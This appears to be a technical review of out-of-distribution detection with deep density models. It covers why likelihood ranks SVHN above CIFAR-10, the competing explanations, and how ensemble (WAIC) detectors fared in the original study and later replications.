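# Out-of-distribution detection with ensembles or extra data: how the methods work and what they require

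## What unsupervised detection asks for and how likelihood fails

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning system comes from the same source as the system's training data. Data from that source are called in-distribution, and a detector should flag all other data as OOD. The task matters because neural networks often give confident answers on inputs unlike anything in their training set. A hospital using such a network would rather have it abstain or pass the case to a person than guess.

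An out-of-distribution detector can be built without labels or example outliers. It uses a density model, which is a generative model that assigns each input x a probability density p(x) or a bound on it. The detector fits this model to the training data and rejects inputs with low density. Christopher Bishop proposed this method for neural networks in 1994. On images, it can fail because the model assigns some foreign datasets a higher density than its own training data. The best-known fixes add something to the single density model, such as more models or a set of example outliers. Whether such an addition is worthwhile depends partly on why the original method fails, which researchers still disagree about.

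### The task and its measures

*Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formulation. A designer uses unlabelled examples from a distribution P to build a score function S(x). At test time, the detector accepts an input as in-distribution if S(x) exceeds a threshold λ, and flags it otherwise. λ is usually set so that about 95% of in-distribution data is accepted. With a density model, the natural score is the log-likelihood, log p(x). Detection is fully unsupervised when both training and tuning use only unlabelled in-distribution data.

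Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, concede that judging one input at a time may look ill-posed, since it means comparing two distributions using a single sample from the second. They keep this formulation because a model that serves anonymous users over the internet may receive only one request from each user, and each user may be a different source. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish this from the easier task of judging a whole batch. They object to the batch version because real inputs seldom arrive in groups that are all in-distribution or all OOD.

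Any threshold trades missed outliers against false alarms. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, describes the usual way to summarize this trade-off, which is to plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves across its whole range. The area under that curve, AUROC, is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more anomalous than a random in-distribution input. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. A second measure, FPR95, is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector falsely flags when its threshold catches 95% of the outliers, in the convention of *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018).

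Computing either number requires labelled outliers, which an operator in the field usually doesn't have. The operator can set the false-alarm rate by calibrating on in-distribution data, but can't tell what share of outliers the detector misses.

### Three families of density model

An autoregressive model factors the density of an image into a product, p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ given x₁) · p(x₃ given x₁ and x₂) and so on, and a neural network predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. PixelCNN and its successor PixelCNN++ work this way and compute the density exactly.

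A normalizing flow is an invertible function that turns an image x into a latent vector z of the same size. The designer fixes a simple prior distribution over z, nearly always a standard Gaussian, and the change-of-variables formula then gives the exact density of the image:

log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The first term is the log-density of the latent vector. The second, the volume term, measures how much the function stretches or squeezes space around x. Two widely used flows, RealNVP and Glow, build the function from coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of its input unchanged and uses that part to compute a scale and a shift for the rest.

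Flow matching is a newer technique that replaces the stack of layers with continuous motion. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) mix a noise sample Z with a training image X as X_t = (1 − t)Z + tX, and train a network to predict the direction X − Z from the mixture. Following the predicted directions from noise generates an image. Running the motion backwards from an image gives its latent vector, and an integral of the vector field's divergence along the path replaces the volume term.

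A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs an encoder, which maps an image to a distribution over latent codes, with a decoder, which maps codes back to images. It gives only a lower bound on log p(x). The bound is the expected log-probability of reconstructing x from its code, minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the code's distribution and the prior. KL(A‖B) is the average of log(a(x)/b(x)) over samples from A, where a and b are the densities of A and B. It measures how badly B describes data from A and is zero only when A and B are the same.

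Training in all three families raises the log-likelihood of the training images, or the bound on it. A density must integrate to one, so raising it in one place lowers it elsewhere. This seemed to imply that unfamiliar images would have low likelihoods.

### The likelihood failure

The standard counterexample pairs CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, with SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from Google Street View. No person would confuse the two, but between October and December 2018 three groups reported that density models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihood to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images.

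*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports likelihood in bits per dimension. This is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN. An image in either set has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. Likewise, a Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing thumbnails, averaged 2.958 on Fashion-MNIST test images and 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

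Histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution was shifted toward higher likelihoods, so a few unusual images could not explain the higher average. PixelCNN and a VAE gave the same result. The gap was present throughout training, so early stopping would not have helped. The effect occurs in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 the lower likelihood.

The other two groups reported the failure as detection scores. The PixelCNN++ model of Hendrycks and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.158 on SVHN with an FPR95 of 98.8%, so catching 95% of the house numbers would have meant rejecting nearly all the legitimate photographs. Choi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.075 with Glow. Nearly eight years later, Bomatter and colleagues found much the same with a flow matching model built on a modern image-generation architecture.

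| Experiment | Model | Training data | OOD data | AUROC of log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.158 |
| Choi and colleagues | Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.075 |
| Choi and colleagues | VAE | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.423 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 |
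| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | CelebA (celebrity faces) | SVHN | 0.179 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 |

An AUROC near 0.1 is far worse than guessing, so the score separates inliers from outliers well but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the score's sign doesn't solve the problem, because it would raise the flow matching model's AUROC from 0.105 to 0.895 but lower that of the opposite pair from 0.980 to 0.020. Choosing the sign separately for each pair requires knowing about the outliers.

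The result in the CelebA row can depend on how experimenters resize the images, because enlarging images blurs them and a detector can use the blur to tell the datasets apart. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the higher-resolution images instead of enlarging the lower-resolution ones.

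Tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images suggest that likelihood depends on how much fine detail an image contains. With the same flow matching model, log-likelihood perfectly separated images with added Gaussian noise from clean ones (AUROC 1.00), but the AUROC was only 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for altered contrast. Noise adds fine detail and lowers likelihood, while blur removes detail and raises it. Images of a single flat colour have the least detail, and the Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues gave them the highest likelihood of any input they tried, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

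### Rival explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues offered a geometric account. Expand log p to second order around the mean of the data. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have roughly the same mean, so the lower-order terms cancel, and the advantage of the OOD distribution Q over the training distribution P reduces to

E_Q[log p] − E_P[log p] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p · (Σ_Q − Σ_P)}

where Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices of the pixel values. If log p curves downward from its centre, the second derivative is negative and the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood. SVHN has the smaller variance in all three colour channels (49.6 against 61.9 in the first, for instance). In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The account predicts that moving pixel values towards mid-grey should raise an image's likelihood, and it does. But the expansion is only accurate near the mean, and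 the paper derives the sign of the result only for flows whose volume term is constant.

High-dimensional geometry gives a more general reason to distrust density. The log-density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is a constant minus ‖z‖²/2, so it peaks at the origin. But ‖z‖² is a sum of 3,072 squared standard normal variables, with mean 3,072 and standard deviation about 78, so nearly every sample lies within two units of radius √3,072 ≈ 55.4. Samples almost never fall near the origin, even though the density there is e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than at that radius, because the region around the origin has so little volume.

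The shell is the Gaussian's typical set, the region that holds nearly all of a distribution's probability but need not contain its points of highest density. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) gives the formal definition, in which a sequence of N independent draws is typical if the average of −log₂ p(xₙ) is within a small ε of the distribution's entropy. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applied the idea to detection. SVHN images may lie where a CIFAR-10 model has high density but negligible probability mass. If so, a detector should flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones.

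The evidence that typicality explains what real networks do is weaker. A well-fitted Glow model should map CIFAR-10 images to the shell at radius 55.4, but Choi and colleagues found that theirs mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to shells with mean radii between 42 and 54. Distance from the proper shell separated SVHN moderately well (AUROC 0.744) but ranked CelebA faces as less anomalous than the training data (0.229), and they called it premature to treat typicality as the sole cause. Nalisnick and colleagues' decomposition of their own Glow model also fits the simple explanation poorly. SVHN's latent vectors had slightly lower density than CIFAR-10's, so they were not clustered near the origin, and the volume term produced the inversion. When they forced the volume term to be constant, the inversion remained, and in that case the latent density had to account for all of it.

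*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) finds that some energy-based models, which learn a density only up to a constant factor, assign lower likelihood to the outliers that flows and VAEs fail to detect, even though the energy-based models' densities at OOD points can be inaccurate. The paper adds that typicality is a property of independent sequences, and that constructing such a sequence from image data may be too difficult with finite samples and imperfect models.

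*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports a clear negative correlation between an image's likelihood and estimates of its complexity, such as its size after compression. This matches the results with blur and noise, but it doesn't show how the network produces the correlation.

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the mechanism of this failure in coupling layers. A layer that outputs large scale factors contributes a large volume term to the likelihood, but those factors also enlarge the latent vector, which lowers the density unless the shift almost cancels the pixels being scaled. The likelihood is therefore high whenever the layer can predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones. With the usual checkerboard split, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture.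 A RealNVP model trained on clothing easily predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits, and its scale factors were largest over backgrounds and flat patches.

The experimenters then split the image into top and bottom halves, so that neighbouring pixels were of little use for predicting the hidden half. Later layers still reconstructed the hidden half of unfamiliar digits, because the first layer had encoded information about one half in the other. Limited capacity does not explain the failure, since a flow trained explicitly to give one dataset high likelihood and another low likelihood did so. Ordinary training does not require this distinction. Any solution short of the global optimum leaves some probability outside the training distribution, and the architecture determines where that probability falls, because moving it around does not change the training objective.

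*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) supports this reading. It finds the inversion in models with convolutions and coupling layers, and a milder form in flows built from dense networks. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) attribute part of the inversion to the prior. A single-peaked Gaussian cannot map neatly onto data in separate clusters, so regions of high density remain between the clusters. When they trained VAEs on only trousers and sneakers, switching to a two-peaked prior raised the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits from about 1,648 to 2,822. But to their surprise, models with a single-peaked prior still failed when trained on only one of the two garments, where there should have been little mismatch between the prior and the data.

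If the problem is leftover mass, imperfect models may be at fault rather than likelihood itself. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath argued this in 2021, against the typical-set account. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, spell out what follows from that argument's premise. Suppose the two distributions do not overlap, which seems fair for house numbers and photographs of horses. A perfect model of one would then give samples from the other zero density and a log-likelihood of minus infinity. Real models do not, so estimation error must be at least part of the cause.

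*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) had made a similar argument with a one-dimensional toy example. The data have separate modes, and the best-fitting Gaussian spreads over them and has its highest density at zero, a value highly atypical of the real data.

Better generative models will not necessarily solve the problem, because a lower test loss is no evidence of a better detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) took a Gaussian model that fitted its in-distribution data well and gradually moved its covariance towards the identity matrix. As the fit got worse, detection steadily improved. The paper also finds no strong association between a generative model's quality and its ability to detect outliers, and reports that the Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, can fail catastrophically. These results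 don't refute the estimation-error view, since a model can improve on its training distribution while its errors elsewhere stay the same. In 2024, Li and colleagues still described the ultimate cause of the problem as unresolved.

### The entropy decomposition

A good deal of the dispute fits into a few lines of algebra, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem set out. Let P be the in-distribution source, Q the OOD source with density q, and p the model's density. Write H(Q) = −E_Q[log q] for the entropy of Q, roughly a measure of how spread out it is. Adding and subtracting log q inside the average gives

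E_Q[log p] = E_Q[log q] − E_Q[log(q/p)] = −H(Q) − KL(Q‖p)

In the same way, E_P[log p] = −H(P) − KL(P‖p). Subtracting the first from the second:

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

Detection by likelihood needs the left side to be positive. Good training helps by driving KL(P‖p) towards zero. A large KL(Q‖p) also helps, and we expect one when Q is very different from the training data. The two entropies do not depend on the model. If P is much more varied than Q, then H(Q) − H(P) is strongly negative and can outweigh KL(Q‖p) even when p is a perfect model of P. Swapping the datasets reverses the sign of the entropy difference, which is consistent with the failure occurring in only one direction.

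Suppose P is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the model p matches it perfectly, and Q is the same Gaussian with its standard deviation cut to 0.9. In natural-log units, KL(Q‖p) is about 32, while H(P) exceeds H(Q) by about 324. The model therefore gives the OOD data a log-likelihood about 292 higher on average. In this example, the variance, typical-set and entropy accounts all describe the same difference between the distributions, because Q has lower variance and lower entropy, and its samples concentrate near a radius of 49.9 instead of 55.4.

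Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also bound the probability that a single OOD input has a higher likelihood than an in-distribution one, since a difference in averages doesn't show how often this happens. Let μ be the OOD data's mean advantage in log-likelihood, and let σ² be the sum of the variances of the two log-likelihoods. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random OOD input has a higher likelihood than a random in-distribution one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the Gaussian example, σ² is about 2,544 and this probability is at least 97%, so even a perfect density model has an AUROC of at most 0.03 when low likelihood is used to flag OOD inputs.

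The identity holds for every model and every pair of datasets for which the terms are finite, so it cannot show what causes likelihood to fail. The disputed effects of architecture and estimation error are all contained in KL(Q‖p). If the two sources do not overlap, that term is infinite for a perfect model, and no entropy gap can offset it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that model fit may be part of the problem. They did not measure the terms on real images, because estimating entropy in high dimensions is an unsolved problem.

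Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, came closer to a test. They added slight Gaussian noise only to SVHN images, which raises H(Q), and scored the results with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. AUROC climbed steadily with the noise, as the entropy term predicts, and was close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01. But noise also destroys the local smoothness that lets coupling layers predict hidden pixels, so the low-level account explains the result about equally well. The procedure is also not usable as a detector, because it requires knowing in advance which images to add noise to.

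### What a remedy may add

These diagnoses point to different cures, and most of the cures bring in something beyond one model and its unlabelled training set. The additions are of six kinds:

- More models. Choi and colleagues train five and penalise inputs on which the likelihoods disagree, as a guard against estimation error.
- Auxiliary outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tune their density model on images from a large web collection, so that it learns to score them lower than CIFAR-10.
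- A background model. A second density model, of general images or of corrupted training images, supplies a log-likelihood to subtract from the first. The term H(Q) then cancels in expectation.
- Validation outliers, which play no part in training but help the designer choose settings.
- Batches of test inputs. The batch-normalization method, for example, computes a network's internal statistics from the group of inputs under test.
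- Pretrained features. Kim and Yoon compare each input with stored training examples, using a network pretrained on a large public image collection, and let the similarity decide how much noise to add.

An ensemble is fully unsupervised and requires only extra computation. Methods that use outliers for training or validation are not unsupervised. A background model may or may not be, depending on its training data and how its designer tunes it. Methods that use batches or pretrained features need no explicit outliers, but batch methods make an assumption about how inputs arrive, and pretrained features depend on many images from outside the training distribution.

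## Ensembles of density models

An ensemble detector uses several density models, trained separately on the same data, and compares their log-likelihoods for each new input. Models trained on the same set of photographs should give similar values for another photograph of that kind, and less similar values for a different kind of image. If so, the detector can penalise disagreement between the models to catch out-of-distribution inputs whose likelihood is misleadingly high.

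Choi and colleagues built the best-known detector of this type in 2018 (paper revised in 2019). They reported that it separated CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers perfectly, while a single model did far worse than guessing. Two groups that later ran the detector on the same pair of datasets got AUROCs of 0.146 and 0.332, and a third also could not reproduce the published performance.

### How the score works

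Choi and colleagues train five models with the same architecture on the full training set, starting each from different random parameter values. For CIFAR-10 the models are Glow flows. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST they are VAEs, with a tightened bound on log p(x) that uses 16 sampled latent codes. To score an image x, the detector computes log p(x) under each model and combines the five values:

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

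A low score marks the image as OOD.

The variance is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which model parameters are right. Many parameter settings fit the training set about equally well. Training pushes all five models towards similar likelihoods for photographs like those in the training set. The training objective doesn't do this for an image of a house number, so the likelihood each model assigns to it may depend on that model's initial parameters.

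In Bayesian terms, the training data define a posterior distribution over parameters, which weights each setting by its prior plausibility and by how well it explains the data. Ideally, the score's mean and variance would be taken over this posterior. Nobody can sample exactly from the posterior of a large neural network, so Choi and colleagues use separately trained models instead, as in deep ensembles, an earlier method for classifiers. They argue that the randomness of gradient training spreads the trained models over good solutions, roughly as posterior sampling would. However, five models are a small sample, and they are not guaranteed to represent different parts of the posterior in proportion to their probability.

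The formula comes from the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to estimate how well a model will predict new data. A model's average log-likelihood on its training set overestimates this, and the variance term corrects for it. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that the theory assumes a fixed data distribution. OOD detectors are needed because that assumption may be false. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* likewise finds no rigorous argument that the criterion measures how well an input fits a model. The support for using it as a detector is therefore experimental.

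Detection has to rely mostly on the variance term. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato note that averaging likelihoods across an ensemble had already failed to help, as expected if every member assigns high likelihood to the OOD images.

### A worked example and the choice of units

Suppose image A is a CIFAR-10 photograph and image B is a house number. Under five models, A has a mean log-likelihood of −7,000 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) and a variance of 100. B has a mean of −5,000 and a variance of 3,600. Likelihood alone ranks B as the more normal image. The scores are:

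A: −7,000 − 100 = −7,100

B: −5,000 − 3,600 = −8,600

B now has the lower score, so a threshold between the two flags B and accepts A.

This result depends on the units. Converting the log-likelihood of a 3,072-value image to bits per dimension means dividing by 3,072 × ln 2, or about 2,129. This divides the means by 2,129 and the variances by its square, about 4.5 million. The variance then changes either score by less than 0.001, and the order reverses, with A scoring −3.287 and B scoring −2.349.

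The criterion is defined in nats, and applying the formula to bits per dimension effectively gives plain likelihood. But there is no special reason to use nats for separating two sources of images. Changing units is equivalent to multiplying the variance by some weight λ, and the theory behind the criterion doesn't determine which λ detects outliers best. In the example, B has the lower score only if λ is above 2,000/3,500, or about 0.57. Tuning λ for detection would require validation outliers, which an unsupervised method doesn't use.

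Because the variance squares each difference, small disagreements between models can have a large effect on the score. In the Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues, SVHN's average log-likelihood is about 2,290 nats higher than CIFAR-10's. If five such models agreed closely on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 nats on SVHN would cancel that advantage. Those 48 nats are about 1% of an SVHN image's log-likelihood, so the result can depend on whether five training runs agree to within 1%.

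### The original results

With Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, the ensemble raised AUROC from 0.075 to 1.00 on SVHN and from 0.756 to 0.997 on CelebA faces. The gain was small (0.938 to 0.956) on shrunken photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection. AUROC stayed near 0.50 on CIFAR-10 photographs flipped horizontally or vertically. This is arguably the right result for horizontal flips, since a mirrored photograph of a truck still looks ordinary. Vertical flips do produce unusual photographs, and ODIN, a detector that relies on a trained classifier, scored 0.842 on them.

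AUROC also rose for the VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST, from 0.423 to 0.766 on MNIST digits and from 0.568 to 0.796 on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Choi and colleagues got these figures after retraining the models with the weight on the KL term of the VAE objective cut from 1 to 0.1, because the early models had done badly on all the OOD datasets. Since they made this change after seeing the detector fail on outliers, the Fashion-MNIST results are less than fully unsupervised.

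The ensemble's clearest success was on adversarial images, which an attacker alters to raise a model's likelihood. Likelihood scored essentially zero on these for both sets of VAEs, while the ensemble scored 1.00. An ensemble should be good at detecting such images, because an image that exploits one model's peculiarities is unlikely to exploit those of four others in the same way.

Disagreement was less useful among the discriminators of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to distinguish real images from generated ones. Choi and colleagues trained several on CIFAR-10 and used the variance of their outputs as a score. Compared with a single discriminator, this raised detection performance from 0.572 to 0.744 on CelebA but lowered it from 0.683 to 0.623 on SVHN.

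Other papers soon used the Glow figures in their comparisons. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* copied them into its results table. The ensemble was the only generative method in that table to beat the paper's own detector, which it did on SVHN and CelebA.

### Why the authors found their result puzzling

The score worked on SVHN, but Choi and colleagues thought it should not have. If typicality explains why likelihood fails, a detector has to recognise inputs that are too close to the peak of the density. They tested whether the score could do this on a toy problem, fitting ensembles of ten Gaussians to samples from a Gaussian. The score was highest at the centre and fell steadily with distance, as likelihood does.

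A simpler version of the problem shows why. Let the data come from a Gaussian in d dimensions with variance 1 in every direction, and let the model know everything except the mean, which it estimates from n examples. With no prior preference among means, the posterior is a Gaussian around the sample mean with variance 1/n in each direction. If we put the origin at the sample mean, then

variance of log p(x) = ‖x‖²/n + d/(2n²)

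WAIC(x) = constant − (1/2 + 1/n)‖x‖²

The variance is smallest at the centre, because a small shift in the mean changes the density least there. Subtracting the variance makes the score fall a little faster than log-likelihood with distance from the centre, but it doesn't change the order of inputs, so the atypical point at the exact centre still gets the best score.

Choi and colleagues found that real Glow models behaved differently from this toy example. The distance of latent vectors from the origin varied more from model to model for SVHN and CelebA images than for CIFAR-10 images, which allowed the variance term to work. They suggested that the likelihood of SVHN images might be very sensitive to a model's starting point and architectural settings. If so, the method depends on an instability that a different architecture or training recipe could remove.

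### Attempts to reproduce the result

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* reports the replication closest to the original. It also used five Glow models but could not match the published performance, so architecture alone doesn't explain the difference between the original and later results.

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) used the ensemble as a baseline for their own method. With five PixelCNN++ models for images, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.146 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.221 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, compared with 0.095 and 0.089 for likelihood. The standard error on the SVHN figure was 0.089. Ren and colleagues estimated it by resampling from 30 training runs and warn that this procedure can understate the true error. The result evidently depended a good deal on which models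 were in the ensemble.

They also tried the method on bacterial DNA. Five recurrent networks learned to predict each base from the ones before it, using sequences from ten genera known before 2011. The OOD test sequences came from 60 genera discovered after the start of 2016. The ensemble scored 0.628 and a single model 0.626.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato computed the score with five VAEs, and it did worse than likelihood on all three of their benchmarks. For one benchmark, they trained on eight of the Fashion-MNIST clothing classes and treated the other two as OOD, which is a harder task than telling clothes from digits.

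Bomatter and colleagues ran the broadest replication in 2026, training five flow matching models on each of three datasets and testing all six pairings.

| Experiment | Models | Training data | OOD data | Likelihood AUROC | WAIC AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| Ren and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.146 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.332 |
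| Choi and colleagues | Glow | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.450 |
| Choi and colleagues | VAE | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 |
| Ren and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.221 |
| Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato | VAE | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.557 | 0.541 |
| Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato | VAE | Fashion-MNIST, 8 classes | Other 2 classes | 0.565 | 0.446 |
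| Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato | VAE | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.745 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.736 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.609 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.449 |

Ensembles can also make detection worse on easy pairs, which matters as much as their failure on hard ones. A flow matching model trained on SVHN detects CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly by likelihood (AUROC 0.980), but adding four more models and a variance term lowers the AUROC to 0.745. Across the six flow matching pairs, the average AUROC falls from 0.58 to 0.55.

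*Out of distribution detection for intra-operative functional imaging* (2019) reported a favourable result in medicine, where it applied the score to optical measurements of tissue. In simulated data, the samples with poor scores were concentrated in the region left out of the training set. An organ from outside the training domain produced noisier scores with a heavier tail than the in-domain organs, and a change of lighting altered the scores drastically. However, the scores for in-domain organs had a much heavier tail than those for the test data, so a strict threshold would also have flagged some in-domain tissue.

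### What the variance measures

Li and colleagues analyse how much the score can add to likelihood. With P as the in-distribution source and Q as the OOD source, the average gap between their scores splits into two parts:

E_P[WAIC] − E_Q[WAIC] = (E_P[mean log p] − E_Q[mean log p]) + (E_Q[variance] − E_P[variance])

The first bracket is the ordinary likelihood gap, which is negative when likelihood fails. The second bracket is positive, so that the ensemble widens the average gap, only if the variance is larger on OOD inputs. Li and colleagues expect a very large ensemble to deliver this improvement in practice. But adding models only makes the estimate of the second bracket more precise. Its sign depends on the data, the architecture and the training procedure.

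Bomatter and colleagues' plot of the variances for their CIFAR-10 ensemble shows heavy overlap between SVHN and CIFAR-10. They suspect that flow matching models give much more stable likelihoods than Glow does, which would leave little disagreement for the score to use. This can't be the whole explanation, because if the five models had agreed almost exactly, the score on SVHN would have stayed near the 0.105 that likelihood gets. It was 0.332, so the variances must have been large enough in nats to reorder many images. For the same reason, a mix-up between nats and bits per dimension is an unlikely cause.

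Sampling error explains the results better. If log-likelihoods follow a normal distribution across training runs, the variance estimated from five models has a standard error of about 71% of its true value. Suppose the true standard deviation is 50 nats for every image. The variance term is then 2,500 on average, with random error of nearly 1,800, which is comparable to the likelihood advantage of SVHN. Noise of this size pulls any AUROC towards 0.5, raising scores below 0.5 and lowering those above it. Five of the six flow matching pairs moved towards 0.5, and the sixth, CIFAR-10 against CelebA, was already at chance. On this explanation, the apparent improvement on SVHN comes from noise that partly randomises a wrong ranking.

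Ensembles also miss errors that all their members share, because variance across starting points can reveal only errors that change with the starting point. The weakness that Kirichenko and colleagues found in coupling layers will tend to appear in all five flows built from them, in which case the flows' agreement about an image of a house number doesn't show that the image resembles the training data.

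Giving the ensemble adjustable weights does not solve the problem. *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* (2026), a paper on particle physics, freezes independently trained flows and combines them into a weighted mixture, so that uncertainty about the weights represents uncertainty about the density. At any point, the density of a mixture with non-negative weights lies between the lowest and highest densities of its members, so if every flow overestimates the density there, the mixture does too.

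### Does more data make disagreement useless?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues more generally against using epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having limited data. As in-distribution data accumulates, the posterior narrows around one set of parameters, and in the limit the uncertainty disappears for every input. OOD inputs still exist in that limit, so epistemic uncertainty can't be a measure of whether an input is OOD. A detector that relies on it should therefore get worse as its training set grows.

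The paper tests this with a classifier that distinguishes aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. It fits a final linear layer to image features from a network trained on ImageNet, and approximates the posterior over that layer's parameters with a Gaussian. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single best-fitting model.

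Classifier ensembles are nonetheless useful at ordinary dataset sizes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compares three measures of epistemic uncertainty in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Mutual information, which is high when individual models make confident but conflicting predictions, separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably, though the ranking may depend on the type of shift, according to the paper. The comparison used a fixed training set, so it does not rule out that ensembles become less useful as the amount of data grows.

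The argument only partly carries over to density models. A classifier's uncertainty is about labels, and the classifiers in an ensemble can all label a dog as a truck because their training never required them to distinguish the two. Density models estimate p(x) itself. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato observe that perfect density estimators would all assign low likelihood to an OOD input. The variance across the ensemble would then vanish, but the WAIC score would reduce to an accurate log-likelihood, which is enough to detect OOD inputs when the in-distribution and OOD sources don't overlap.

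The variance correction is not enough when the sources overlap and the OOD source has much lower entropy. In the toy Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training examples, the variance at a typical point is about 0.06, which is far too small to offset the narrower Gaussian's 292-nat advantage in the earlier entropy example. A faithful Bayesian treatment would not fix the likelihood failure here.

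With more data, large networks may not converge on one density as the toy model does. The linear layer in the classifier experiment has a single best solution, and more data brings the layer closer to it, whereas a deep density model has many solutions that fit the training distribution about equally well but differ elsewhere. More photographs of animals and vehicles do little to constrain the densities it assigns to images of house numbers, so disagreement on OOD inputs could persist even with far more data. Training ensembles on increasing fractions of one dataset and tracking the variance on fixed OOD images would test this, but none of the replications varied the size of the training set.

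### Cost and ensemble size

Choi and colleagues trained each Glow model for 200,000 steps on one GPU, so an ensemble of five took a million steps. Bomatter and colleagues report that each of their newer models took about 20 hours to train on an L40S, a data-centre GPU, and about 6 minutes to compute likelihoods for 1,000 images. Five such models therefore take about 100 hours to train and about 1.8 seconds of GPU time to compute likelihoods for each image. Adding four models for each of the three training sets increased the computing time for their cross-dataset experiments from about 100 hours to about 500.

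Memory use also grows in proportion to the number of models. An operator can keep all five sets of parameters in memory at once or load them one after another, which is slower. Running the models on separate processors shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

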